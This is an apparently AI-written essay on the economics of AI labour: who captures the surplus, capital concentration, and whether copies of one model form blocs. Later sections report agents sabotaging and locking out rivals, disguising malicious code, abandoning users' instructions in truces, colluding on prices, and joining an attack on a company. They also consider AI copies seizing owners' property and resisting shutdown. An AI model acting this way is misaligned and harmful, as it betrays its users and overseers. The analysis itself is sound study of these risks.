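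On this account, taxation can create a surplus where there was none. Suppose N farmers share a harvest of 20√N sacks and each needs one sack to live. The population grows until the average farmer produces exactly one sack. If a ruler then starts taking a fixed share of the harvest, the population shrinks until the remaining farmers, who now have more land each, again keep one sack each.

| Share of harvest taken | Farmers | Total harvest | Ruler's income | Each farmer keeps |
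|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 400 | 400 | 0 | 1 |
| 20% | 256 | 320 | 64 | 1 |
| 50% | 100 | 200 | 100 | 1 |
| 80% | 16 | 80 | 64 | 1 |

The farmers live at subsistence in every row, whether they have no ruler or one who takes most of the harvest, so we can infer almost nothing from their income about who holds power. The example leaves out bandits, who can also steal stored grain. If a ruler keeps bandits away, the farming population may be larger than it would be without a ruler.

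Mayshar and colleagues tested their proposal on more than 1,200 societies that anthropologists had described, most of them in the 19th and early 20th centuries. They ranked political organisation on a five-level scale, from no authority above the local community to a large state. Rulers might have forced people to grow grain, so the researchers also used a method based on how well local conditions suited cereals compared with roots and tubers. Societies that grew cereals ranked about 0.7 to 1.2 levels higher, depending on the method. After accounting for crop type, the researchers found no significant effect of land productivity.

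They found similar patterns in other data. After Columbus, ships carried maize, potatoes, cassava and other crops between continents, which changed what each region could grow. Political hierarchy increased where this exchange gave cereals a larger advantage over roots, but not where it only made land more productive. In archaeological data, signs of complex societies increased after farming began, but mainly where the first crops were probably cereals.

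Mayshar and colleagues acknowledge that none of these tests is conclusive. Even if no one seized cereals, they could also have encouraged hierarchy by making communal storage or long-distance trade worthwhile.

*The Origin of the State* (Cook, Duprey and colleagues, 2023), a replication, closely reproduced the original study's main results for the anthropological data, but these results weakened under several other reasonable methods. Limiting the influence of the most extreme 3% of values for the cereal advantage halved the main estimate, which was no longer statistically significant. Among farming societies, those that relied more on farming had more complex hierarchies, whether they grew cereals or tubers. The replication did not re-examine the other data sets, so the idea that seizable crops helped states to form remains plausible, but the claim that land productivity had no effect is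 less secure.

### The children of the rich

The elite power described so far came from what elites could take, but wealthy families may also have multiplied faster. In *Survival of the Richest*, Clark and Hamilton (2006) found that among English people who left wills between 1585 and 1638, the richest had twice as many children as the poorest.

In a population that isn't growing, most of these children can't stay rich. Suppose the richest tenth of couples raise four children each, twice as many as they need to replace themselves. If the number of rich households stays the same, at least half of those children must become poorer than their parents. The descendants of the rich then spread through the whole population.

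Clark argued in *A Farewell to Alms* that this downward movement helped prepare England for the Industrial Revolution. He summarises the argument in *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe* by saying that the movement favoured the culture, "and perhaps even the genes", of people oriented towards economic success. He also considers the objection that large, unhealthy cities might have reversed the process by the 17th century, so that the poor left more survivors than the rich.

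Other researchers question which class had the evolutionary advantage. Averages based only on parents can mislead because they leave out people who died childless, however rich they were. De la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf (2017), in *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England*, account for childlessness and celibacy and attribute the advantage to the middle class.

Economics from the Top Down's *A Review of Gregory Clark’s “A Farewell to Alms”* (2019) rejects Clark's explanation of the Industrial Revolution but accepts that it contains "an uncomfortable grain of truth". This seems fair, because records of births and deaths can show that the rich had more surviving children, but not that those children inherited whatever made their parents rich, or that such traits caused industrialisation.

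For the distribution of power, the downward mobility matters more than the dispute about its causes. A lineage could become very common in England without ruling it, because descendants didn't automatically inherit land or office. Similarly, an AI model could be the most widely copied without controlling any of the hardware it runs on.

### From peasants to AI agents

Domar's calculation suggests that control over AI agents would matter most early on, while they were scarce and earned far more than they cost to run. If an agent could take its work to any data centre, hosts would have to compete for it. An owner who could stop it from moving would keep the difference between its earnings and its running costs, as a Russian landowner did with a serf. Once copying had reduced earnings to running costs, that difference would disappear, and owning hardware would matter more, as owning land did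 once labour was cheap.

Domar joked that Moscow could have avoided serfdom by waiting a few hundred years for its population to grow. The number of AI agents could grow much faster than Moscow's population did, so owning them might be especially profitable for only a short time. But laws written during that time could last, as serfdom did. The Russian case also suggests that companies might disagree about those laws, since a company able to attract agents from its rivals would gain from laws that let them move.

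Hardware would also be easy to seize. A large data centre can't move, and it is even easier to find than a granary because it uses a great deal of electricity, which a government can measure or cut off. Small models on personal computers are more like cassava, since officials would have to search millions of homes to find them all. A thief can also copy a model file without taking it from its owner, which isn't possible with grain or cassava. Governments could therefore find it easier to control where large numbers of copies run than who has the model.

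Other parts of agrarian history depend on human biology. Replacing a peasant who starved took nearly two decades, which gave a far-sighted lord a reason to leave peasants enough to eat. The owner of an AI agent can switch off a copy when business is poor and restart it later from the same file.

The Black Death strengthened workers' bargaining power because it killed workers and spared the land. A war that destroyed half of all data centres but left the models safe in storage could have the opposite effect. In the earlier example, about 312 machines would remain instead of 625, and the last copy would add $2.83 an hour instead of $2. Because the copies are interchangeable, the extra 83 cents would go to the owners of the surviving machines.

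Landed families had to divide their estates or leave some of their children with little, and a ruler's death could start a war over the succession. A company can start a million more copies of an AI agent without dividing its shares among them, and it can outlive its founders. AI wealth could therefore stay concentrated for longer than landed wealth, unless governments taxed it or competitors took it.

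Milanovic and colleagues suggest that elites might not take the whole surplus because of the risk of rebellion and the cost of policing. Peasants could burn a manor house, and soldiers could refuse to attack them. AI copies have no bodies to storm a building with, and an owner with secure control of the hardware could switch off any that refused to work. If AI systems also replaced soldiers and police, a ruler would need the loyalty of far fewer humans, and people who had lost their jobs could not threaten to strike. The ruler would instead depend on the AI systems to obey him. If they could resist being switched off or turn the weapons they operated against him, they would be much more dangerous to him than a peasant revolt.

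## Who receives the surplus when AI labour earns only its running cost

Agrarian elites lived on whatever the land produced beyond what its farmers needed. AI copies that earn only their running cost would also leave a surplus, but more kinds of owner could claim it, because a working copy needs a chip, electricity, a model and a customer.

### Rent on scarce machines

In the earlier example, 625 copies add about $2,430 an hour and cost $1,250 to run, leaving about $1,180. The economist David Ricardo explained where such a surplus goes. If the worst field in use produces just enough grain to pay for farming it, its owner can charge nothing for it. A field that produces ten more sacks for the same work is worth ten more sacks to any farmer, so its owner can charge that much. Economists call this payment Ricardian rent.

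The jobs in the example are like fields that yield different amounts to their owners. The first job is worth $50 an hour and a copy can do it for $2, so whoever controls access to it can collect the remaining $48, while the 625th job leaves no surplus to collect.

This assumes that anyone can get a machine at cost. If there are only 100 machines, the last copy adds $5 an hour, so users will bid up to $5 an hour for a machine. Hardware owners can then charge $3 an hour above running cost on every machine.

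| Machines | Value added by the last copy | Total rent to hardware owners | Surplus left for everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | $10.00 | $200 | $180 |
| 100 | $5.00 | $300 | $430 |
| 156 | $4.00 | $310 | $550 |
| 400 | $2.50 | $200 | $930 |
| 625 | $2.00 | $0 | $1,180 |

Like the company that controlled all copying in the earlier example, hardware owners as a group would do best with about 156 machines. But they can keep the number down only by acting together, and everyone else gains from more machines.

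Power companies, rather than chip owners, could collect the $3 if there were plenty of chips but only enough electricity for 100 copies. If there were only enough of each for 100 copies, chip owners and power companies would have to bargain over it.

Hardware owners still earn something when there are 625 machines, because the $2 hourly running cost includes interest for whoever paid for the machine. If $1 of the $2 goes to replacing the machine as it wears out and 40 cents is interest, investors receive $250 an hour from the 625 copies, even though the machines earn no rent.

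### Customers, developers, governments and agents

The share of the surplus that reaches users depends on why each new copy adds less value than the last. Users gain most when the limit is their own demand, and least when it is land or some other input they have to rent. If the first job is worth $50 because one customer badly needs legal advice, competition lets the customer buy the advice for its $2 running cost and keep the remaining $48. If the job is worth $50 because it uses the best site in a harbour, the site's owner can collect the $48. A seller with no competitors could also take much of users' gain by charging each customer a different price.

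A developer can charge only for its model's advantage over the alternatives. Suppose the best free model adds 10% less value in every job. The developer could then charge a tenth of what its copies produce without losing customers. That fee would reduce the number of copies from 625 to about 506 and bring in roughly $218 an hour. If the free model caught up, the fee would fall to zero.

Governments could tax any of these incomes. A tax that took the whole $48 from the first job wouldn't reduce output, because a copy could still do the job for $2. Taxing the $3 that scarce machines earn is riskier, because companies build more machines to earn that $3.

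The agents could claim some of the surplus if the law let them own property. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list the rights of digital beings among the issues new institutions should start to address before AI transforms the economy. An agent that earns $2 an hour and costs $2 to run can't save anything. But if it owned its machine while only 100 existed, it could save $3 an hour, or about $26,000 in a year of continuous work. Agents that acquired property during the scarcity could later live on rent, while copies made after wages had fallen would have only their wages.

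### What the fixed inputs earn

Economists disagree about how much of the income would go to fixed inputs such as land, and how much to machines that people can keep building. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them, and assume that automation proceeds from the easiest to the hardest. In their model, automation lowers wages by making human labour less scarce, while saving raises them by adding machines that make the remaining human tasks more valuable. Whether wages rise or fall depends on which happens faster. If machines can eventually do every task, the wage falls to what an equivalent machine earns.

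In one simulation, where full automation takes 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the last task is automated, and output ends up growing 18% a year. When full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In another simulation, AI automates many tasks quickly but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages still collapse, but they start to recover around year nine, once people have built enough machines for human labour to become scarce again.

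These results change when Korinek and Suh add an input that nobody can produce, such as minerals. Once labour is no longer scarce, output is

Y = A(K + L)^α M^(1 − α)

where A is technology, K is reproducible capital, L is labour and M is the fixed input. Its owners receive a share of 1 − α, no matter how large the economy becomes. The 625-copy example corresponds to an α of about one half, so its fixed inputs receive about half of output. Korinek and Suh set their share at 10% in a simulation where some tasks always remain for humans. Even so, wages peak after about ten years, and labour loses its scarcity after 25.

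Most of the net income in that economy would go to people who had invested in machines. In the simulations, savers require a 4% return and capital loses 10% of its value a year. When growth has stopped and human labour is a negligible part of the economy, about 64% of output replaces worn-out capital, 26% goes to investors as interest and 10% goes to owners of the fixed input. Investors therefore receive 72% of income net of replacement costs, and owners of the fixed input receive 28%. So owning land or minerals would matter less than in the 625-copy example, unless their share of output was much larger than 10%.

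Korinek and Suh treat high returns on computing hardware as temporary. After a sudden advance in AI, hardware is scarce and all new investment goes into it. The return on hardware at first equals the wage of the people it can replace, and that wage falls as companies add machines. Once machines have taken over all the newly automated tasks, wages begin to recover, but the return on hardware keeps falling until it matches that of other capital. The example follows this pattern as the number of machines rises from 100 to 625. Korinek and Suh say the adjustment could last a long time, however.

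Matthew Barnett, writing for Epoch AI, gives land a larger role. He guesses that human wages have a one-in-three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two-in-three chance within a century. He argues that technology can't keep wages up forever, because even 1% annual growth would multiply productivity by about 10^129 in 30,000 years, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, the scarcity of land and energy can push wages down to the cost of the energy an AI needs, which may be less than the cost of feeding a person.

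### Why income could go to computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, reaches a more optimistic conclusion about wages and a more extreme one about ownership. He assumes that AI can do any job with enough computing power, that computing power grows without limit and that markets are competitive. Tasks essential to growth are all eventually automated, although people may still do other work, such as hospitality or the arts. If every task is essential, output approaches

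Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power that would be needed to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit of it. A lawyer whose replacement would use computing power worth $30 an hour can earn $30. She still earns that when the economy is a thousand times larger, because hiring her saves no more computing power than before.

Labour's share of income is H/(Q + H), where H is the computing power of human workers and Q is that of computers. The share is one half when the two are equal and 1% when Q is 99 times H. Restrepo puts the world's current computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and a human brain's at 10^16 to 10^18. Even by the lower estimate, matching eight billion brains would take about 80,000 times today's capacity. But he also cites an estimate that capacity could eventually reach 10^54, which would reduce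 labour's share to almost nothing.

Restrepo argues that in a competitive economy, workers' total wages would be at least as high as before, because workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He acknowledges that this argument fails if other resources are also limited, because people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Barnett is pessimistic because of this competition.

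Restrepo's model also doesn't subtract the cost of building computers, because it takes their growth as given. Its claim that nearly all income goes to computing power is therefore about gross income. If most of that income had to pay for new chips and power stations, owners would have much less to spend than the model suggests. Restrepo proposes sharing the gains through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land.

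### Could the richest families end up owning nearly everything?

Restrepo leaves open who owns the computers. Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, start from Thomas Piketty's argument that inequality tends to grow because rich people save more and get higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as owners accumulated capital, its return fell and wages rose. Robots that can use hammers would remove this limit, and the share of income going to capital could rise from its historical 20–40% towards 100%.

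Income would then be distributed about as unequally as wealth. The Gini coefficient in the United States is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. For publicly traded shares it appears to be well over 0.9, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. Trammell and Patel think an ordinary house would be a poor substitute for shares, because most of its value comes from an ageing building or from being near other people, neither of which helps produce AI.

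Fortunes would compete somewhat as lineages do, with the faster-growing ones taking a rising share of the total. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and earn 20% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a quarter of its income, so its wealth grows at 15%. After 108 years, the family that spends has 1% of their combined wealth. At a return of 5%, the same split would take 384 years. If larger fortunes also earned higher returns, as Trammell and Patel expect, a family's initial wealth would matter as well as how much it saved. They conclude that almost everything would eventually belong to whichever of the richest families saved most and invested for long-run growth, unless taxes or some shock prevented it.

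Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may increase capital's share of income but doubts that the share would approach 100%. He argues that this would require either perfect substitution between people and machines or a return on capital that stays high enough to attract more investment forever. Any lasting shortage, such as of land, could eventually push the return below that level, and capital's share might then stop at 60% or 70%.

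Rapid progress also makes machines obsolete sooner. Suppose an investor requires a 5% annual return on a robot that costs $100,000. The robot has to earn $15,000 in a year if it loses 10% of its value, and $45,000 if a better model causes it to lose 40%. The progress that makes robots more useful can therefore make it harder to profit from owning them.

Albrecht's objection is strongest against a labour share of exactly zero. Korinek and Suh's model with a fixed input supports him there, because capital stops growing and workers keep some share of income. But that share could be tiny if capital was already enormous when it stopped growing. Albrecht also claims that labour would become worthless if machines were perfect substitutes, whereas workers in Restrepo's model still earn the value of the computing power they save.

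The dispute matters for taxation. Trammell and Patel want a highly progressive global tax on capital, and accept that it would slow growth. Albrecht replies that while companies still need workers, a tax that discourages investment also lowers wages. Both could be right, since Albrecht is concerned with the transition and Trammell and Patel with what follows it.

A single country would struggle to impose such a tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one raises its tax on capital, and all new investment goes to the other. Trammell and Patel calculate that the low-tax country would have twice as much of the capital after around a decade if capital earns 5% a year, and in less than a year if it earns 100%. Land can't be moved, but natural resources currently account for only about 5% of global income, so taxing them would not redistribute much until their share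 rose.

### Heavy investment and falling prices

Current spending suggests that hardware owners expect to do well. According to Tom's Hardware (2026), Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than the year before. Not all of this pays for AI hardware, but it gives four companies a large part of the world's new computing capacity. If the assets bought with this money lost a quarter of their value each year and investors required a 10% annual return, the assets would have to earn about $254 billion a year after operating costs. The spending shows that the companies expect such income, but it doesn't guarantee it, and it could lower the rent on every machine by ending the hardware shortage.

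How scarce machines remain depends on which models people want to run. *Economic impact of AI*, from Epoch AI, reports an estimate that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier-model agents at once. Working around the clock, they would supply as many hours as 140 million to 720 million people on a 40-hour week. That is well below the world's workforce of several billion, so hardware owners could collect rent for some time if frontier agents could do most paid work. But the same memory could run billions of agents based on efficient open models, and machines would be much less scarce if those agents were good enough.

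Price trends suggest that users receive more of the surplus. Epoch AI found that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $2 an hour would cost about 15 cents a year later. If the value of extra copies continued to follow the same rule, this fall would increase the 625 copies in the example to about 106,000 and the surplus from $1,180 to about $16,000 an hour. Customers and the owners of other scarce inputs would divide the gain. The benchmarks behind the estimate cover mathematics, science and games of skill, and the cost of using AI for paid work may be falling more slowly.

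A developer can make more profit per dollar of sales even as its prices fall, provided its costs fall faster. This happens, for example, if it cuts its price from $13 to $1 while its costs fall from $12 to 50 cents. It can also charge more for its newest model while older capabilities become cheap. But developers have overtaken one another in model capability so often that this advantage is short-lived, especially for a developer that owns no data centres to rent out.

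Some workers could gain too. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% below what they would have been without AI, but wages in all other occupations grow faster than they would have without it. A plumber could share in the surplus for as long as machines can't do plumbing, even if she owns no capital.

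### Living on capital

Caplan and Hanson expected a future in which people live on their property and machines live on their wages. On Econlib (2011), Caplan summed this up as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots", referring to Julian Simon, an economist who argued that a growing population tends to make people richer. Nick Bostrom was less optimistic. In a passage quoted in *Superintelligence 18*, another instalment of the reading-group guide, he imagined most people as "idle rentiers who eke out a marginal living on their savings", surrounded by anti-aging medicine and other advanced technology that they might not be able to afford.

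Which picture is right depends partly on how many people share the income. Suppose 100 people in the 625-copy economy own everything except the copies' labour. If they divide the $1,180 equally, each receives $11.80 an hour, whereas 1,000 owners would receive $1.18 each. A human population growing 1% a year would double in about 70 years, halving the average income unless the surplus grew. People could therefore fall into a Malthusian trap too, though much more slowly than the copies.

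People who own nothing would also receive much less than the average. If ten of the 100 people hold all the property, they receive $118 an hour each, and the other 90 compete with copies for work at $2 an hour. Commenters on Econlib raised this problem and pointed out that a robot's subsistence wage might be too low to keep a human alive. About a quarter of Americans have no net wealth, according to Trammell and Patel, so they would depend on relatives, charity or the state from the start.

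What people own also matters. Barnett describes AI agents driving up the price of land because people could use it to run computers instead of to grow food. If a field could earn ten times as much from computers as from crops, its rent would rise tenfold. Its owner would become rich, while a tenant might no longer be able to afford to eat. Savings that paid a fixed sum each year would offer little protection.

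The guide's author considers Bostrom's version possible but not especially likely, and thinks people would do well if they had some investments, kept most of their property and did not multiply too fast. Many people already have no investments, but governments could give everyone shares before wages fell.

### Keeping title to property

In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi complains that debates about the economics of AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false. The idea that humans could live on capital assumes that their property would be secure. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson sees a contradiction in assuming both all-powerful AI and stable property law. He thinks an AI-caused disaster is more likely than a future in which a few people own everything.

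Owners would have much to lose if the 625 copies seized the surplus. Divided equally, it would give each copy about $1.89 more an hour, nearly doubling its income. The gain would tempt only agents that wanted more resources, and they would have to organise. Hanson hoped agents would be restrained by their reliance on the same laws as people. But agents could end human ownership and still enforce contracts among themselves, much as governments have confiscated one group's land without abolishing property for everyone else.

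A commenter on *Superintelligence 18* listed other ways efficient groups could take resources from less efficient ones, including hacking, persuasion and politics. Another suggested a central authority to protect everyone's share. The first commenter replied that an authority strong enough to do this would amount to a singleton, so protecting many small owners could require concentrating power.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep a say in government even after their labour is no longer needed, because power can also come from the ability to cause destruction. This is a weak basis for security, because the same AI that makes it easier for individuals to build weapons could help a government watch them. Trammell and Patel also acknowledge that a robotic army could suppress a revolt without popular support. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose spreading data centres and essential parts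 of the chip supply chain across democratic countries. That would make it harder for one government to seize everything, but it wouldn't stop a small group from owning the data centres in every country.

Owners could also lose their wealth without anyone breaking the law. Suppose a family's capital earns 4% a year and an AI manager charges 1% of the capital each year. If the family reinvests the rest, after 100 years it has 62% less than it would have had without the fee. The family would still legally own all of what remained, but if none of its members understood the investments, it could not judge whether the manager was worth its fee.

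## Whether copies of one model act as a bloc

AI copies that wanted to take their owners' property would first have to organise. People find conspiracies difficult because they want different things and any of them might inform on the others. Copies of one model start with the same knowledge and dispositions, so they might find it easier to form a bloc, a group that acts together against outsiders. If they did, a market with a million competing workers, all copied from a few models, could contain only a few independent powers.

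### Shulman's superorganisms

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would favour "superorganisms", groups of related emulations whose members sacrifice themselves for shared aims. He reasoned that people are much more productive when they are rested and focused, so an employer could save an emulation in that state, start a copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. He thought this might multiply productivity severalfold for tasks that take less than an hour. An employer could also train a million copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest. An emulation that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, whereas a member of a superorganism would agree to all of this.

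The same methods produce workers that an organisation can trust. It can test one emulation exhaustively, observe it in staged situations and inspect its software, then run as many copies as it needs. Because experience might change a copy's motives, each copy agrees to be deleted after a limited time and replaced by a fresh one. The organisation therefore has to vet only one mind, instead of vetting and watching a million human employees.

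Trust matters most when no court will enforce a promise, as in a conspiracy. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of revealing it. If they decide independently, the plot stays secret 37% of the time. Copies with the same motives in the same situation would mostly make the same decision, so their plot could stay secret almost 99.9% of the time.

Shulman also thought a superorganism could limit its own numbers without patents or police. In the earlier example, copies that cared only about their lineage's total income could stop at 156, the most profitable number, instead of multiplying to 625, as long as no rival lineage could do the work as well.

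Shulman imagined a war in which either side could destroy the other with a surprise attack but would lose 90% of its own population to retaliation. For individuals who care about their own survival, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism would lose only copies, which it could replace after using the spoils to build new hardware. Countries that banned superorganisms would therefore risk economic decline or defeat, and he expected superorganisms to predominate unless a singleton prevented it.

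Superorganisms might also create a singleton by agreement. Two rival governments could set up joint inspection teams that included copies loyal to each side. Any copy could report cheating, and regular resets would erase any military secrets the inspectors learned. Enough of these treaties could unite all the powers.

In a seminar that year titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, Shulman applied the argument to intelligent software in general. But the owner of an AI model can already delete copies without their consent, as long as the copies can't resist. Owners could therefore get most of the productivity gains without solidarity among the copies. Solidarity would matter more for actions that owners oppose.

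### Hanson's case for contracts

Hanson expected clans of copies to trust one another. He thought the law would make each clan liable for its members' actions, which would give the clan a reason to police them. But he doubted that shared values would produce much larger organisations. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that evolution and human institutions have achieved strong loyalty mainly in small groups such as teams, and much less across nations.

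One reason copies of a model may not act as a bloc is that they adapt to different jobs, and what they learn may be hard to merge into a single mind. Suppose any copy costs $2.00 an hour to run, and in a given job a specialised copy adds $2.00 an hour while a standard copy adds $1.80. An organisation that uses only standard copies then loses money unless each copy's loyalty saves it at least 20 cents an hour.

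Hanson also thought that contracts could achieve most of the gains at lower cost. An emulation could agree, before it was copied, that each copy would end when it could no longer pay for hardware. Society would need property rights anyway to stop clans from robbing one another, and enforcing them within a clan would cost little more. He has argued elsewhere that industrial economies had to weaken family clans so that people could change jobs and deal fairly with strangers. Firms and cities would have similar reasons to watch for nepotism among copies and to avoid depending on one clan.

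This answers Shulman's economic argument well, but his political argument less well. Contracts can replace loyalty in ordinary business, but no court would enforce an agreement to overthrow the government.

### How large a firm of copies could grow

Companies can often produce things more cheaply as they grow, but coordination costs rise faster than the number of employees and eventually stop the growth. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Wei Dai (2019) attributed many of these costs to differences in what people want. For example, managers have to monitor employees, and people withhold information that would help their colleagues. If every worker were an AI that wanted what the chief executive wanted, almost all of these costs would disappear.

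Suppose each worker adds $10 an hour, and conflicting aims cost the firm 2 cents an hour for every pair of workers. The number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the workforce, so the firm does best with about 500 workers. If shared aims reduce the cost per pair by 99%, the best size rises to about 50,000.

Wei Dai saw no efficiency reason why copies of one AI shouldn't control the entire economy. Some countries might therefore try to outcompete everyone else by nationalising their productive resources and putting them under a single AI, perhaps one loyal to a supreme leader. Copies loyal to such a leader would cooperate because they served the same person, who would hold the power.

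But even agents with shared aims must spend effort finding out what the others are doing. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), groups of 10 to 80 agents running the same model spent 12 hours building a computer game. As the groups grew, a smaller share of the agents' code changes made it into the shared program. In groups of 80, the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes, respectively, but completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided most conflicts by having agents work on separate files. Only Sonnet 5 shared files extensively and still completed most of its changes.

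Agents with a common goal can also fail to combine what they know. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options and divided the facts so that the evidence all four shared favoured the wrong one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. These limits suggest that Wei Dai's firm would need more than shared aims, though they may not last, since the newest models did much better on both tests.

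### When copies are selfish

Copies of a mind don't necessarily share a goal. If the original wants more computing time for itself, each copy wants more for itself, and they can become rivals.

Suppose an owner questions two copies separately about a plan they made together, and rewards them with computing time. The table shows how many hours one of them receives.

| | Other copy stays silent | Other copy informs |
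|---|---|---|
| This copy stays silent | 2 | 0 |
| This copy informs | 3 | 1 |

A copy earns an extra hour by informing, whatever the other copy does. Two selfish copies therefore both inform and get one hour each, when they could have had two each by both staying silent. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, in which staying silent is "cooperating" and informing is "defecting".

The dilemma disappears if both copies share the goal of maximizing their lineage's total hours. Staying silent then adds one hour to the total, whether the other copy stays silent (from 3 to 4) or informs (from 2 to 3).

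Loyalty like that between relatives can also work, even if each copy cares more about itself. When a copy stays silent, it loses one hour and the other copy gains two, so silence is worthwhile for a copy that values the other's time at more than half its own. Shulman noticed that even a selfish original would want its copies to be loyal to one another, because if it cares equally about both of its future selves, it would rather they received four hours in total than two.

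Copies with no loyalty to each other might still cooperate because each predicts that the other will choose as it does. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) develops a mathematical version of this reasoning. Suppose both copies intend to inform and one considers silence instead. If b is the probability that the other switches too, silence brings 2b hours on average and informing brings 1, so silence is better when b is above one half. If both intend to stay silent, switching to informing brings an average of 3 − 2b hours instead of 2, so silence is again better when b is above one half, as it is for exact copies, whose b is 1.

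Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Evidential decision theory supports it because a copy's own silence is strong evidence that the other will stay silent, but causal decision theory does not, because neither copy's choice causes the other's. A selfish copy that followed causal decision theory would inform on its exact duplicate. In a single encounter, then, selfish copies need loyalty or evidential reasoning to act together. If they expect to meet again, fear of retaliation can also lead them to cooperate, as it can with strangers.

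### Identical agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also tested copies with different assignments. In each run, three instances of one Claude model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Each run lasted four hours, and each model had 120 runs.

Every model soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing it on purpose. The agents sabotaged one another's work, disabled one another's accounts and disguised malicious code as a rival's. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent locking out the others by force or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though in some of them an agent first locked out its rivals and later reversed the lockout.

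In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest between their versions of the program. The agent using the language Rust looked for criteria that seemed neutral but would probably favour Rust, and the losers accepted the result.

These fights are strong evidence that agents don't form a bloc just because they run the same model. The truces are less reassuring for owners, because the agents that lost gave up what their users had asked for. If agents can negotiate away their instructions to end a fight, they might do the same to pursue something none of their owners wants. Agents running different models could presumably make such bargains too.

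### Identical sellers that colluded

In Anthropic's market experiment, three to eight agents bought goods at the same wholesale price and resold them, each trying to maximise its own profit. In the standard version of this game, customers buy from the cheapest seller, so competition should push the price down to cost. But when the agents could communicate privately, they began colluding almost immediately and agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list.

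Selfish sellers can have good reasons to collude. Suppose five sellers buy at $10, sell at $15 and share 100 customers equally. Each makes $100 a round. A seller that cuts its price by a cent makes $499 once, but if its rivals then cut their prices to $10, it makes nothing afterwards. It would have made more by colluding for five rounds. Sellers running the same model may find it easier to guess each other's prices, but human companies also collude.

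Acting alike can also hurt the agents themselves. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Anthropic's agents could communicate, but they settled on the same strategy and all defected at the same time. In another experiment, agents quickly flooded a limited-capacity system with job submissions. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117.

Training affects whether agents collude. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports that Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated vending business. Anthropic attributed this to training in business and in resisting hostile agents, and the behaviour disappeared when the company left that training out of Opus 4.8. Anderson also reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a lead agent made them more willing to defer to other agents. He adds that when OpenAI agents attacked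 the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, they coordinated with one another, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were taking part.

### How models treat copies of themselves

Kundu and colleagues tested nine language models in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma and told each one how similar it was to the other player. When the researchers didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. Six models went from never cooperating at 0% similarity to always cooperating at 100%, and most of the change occurred by 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but its cooperation fell to zero at higher levels. These percentages are rough because the researchers collected only ten answers for each setting.

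The models' written reasoning suggests that they relied on prediction rather than loyalty. They usually looked for the choice that was best for themselves and expected a similar player to make the same choice, and they rarely mentioned the players' joint welfare. Kundu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, in which cooperation depended on whether a model expected the other player to reason as it did, not on whether both were the same model. Written reasoning can misrepresent how a model reached its decision, but the results of that experiment also suggest that cooperation depends on prediction.

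Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, tested the effect of identity more directly with four models. In each of 20 rounds, a player received 10 points and decided how many to put into a common pool. The pool grew by 60%, and the players split it equally. With two players, each player got back only 0.8 points for every point they contributed, so a selfish player would contribute nothing.

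The researchers first told models, falsely, that they were playing against themselves instead of "another AI agent". This changed average contributions by up to about four points a round. When instructed to pursue the common good, three of the four models contributed less with a supposed copy, and when instructed to be selfish, the same three generally contributed more. The differences became smaller and less consistent when the researchers reworded the instructions.

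Four real copies of each model then played together. When instructed to benefit the group, Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more if it was told that the others were copies. Llama 4 contributed less if told this when its instructions were to be selfish, and GPT-4o showed no significant change. None of the four models consistently favoured its own copies across the experiments.

Models may also fail to recognise a copy from its writing. Long and Teplica cite work by Panickssery and colleagues in which models could distinguish their own text from others', but also a study by Davidson and colleagues that found no consistent self-recognition.

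Only points are at stake in these games. Shulman's superorganisms would need copies that accept deletion or take serious risks for one another, and a model that gives a copy two extra points might not do either.

### What breaks a bloc

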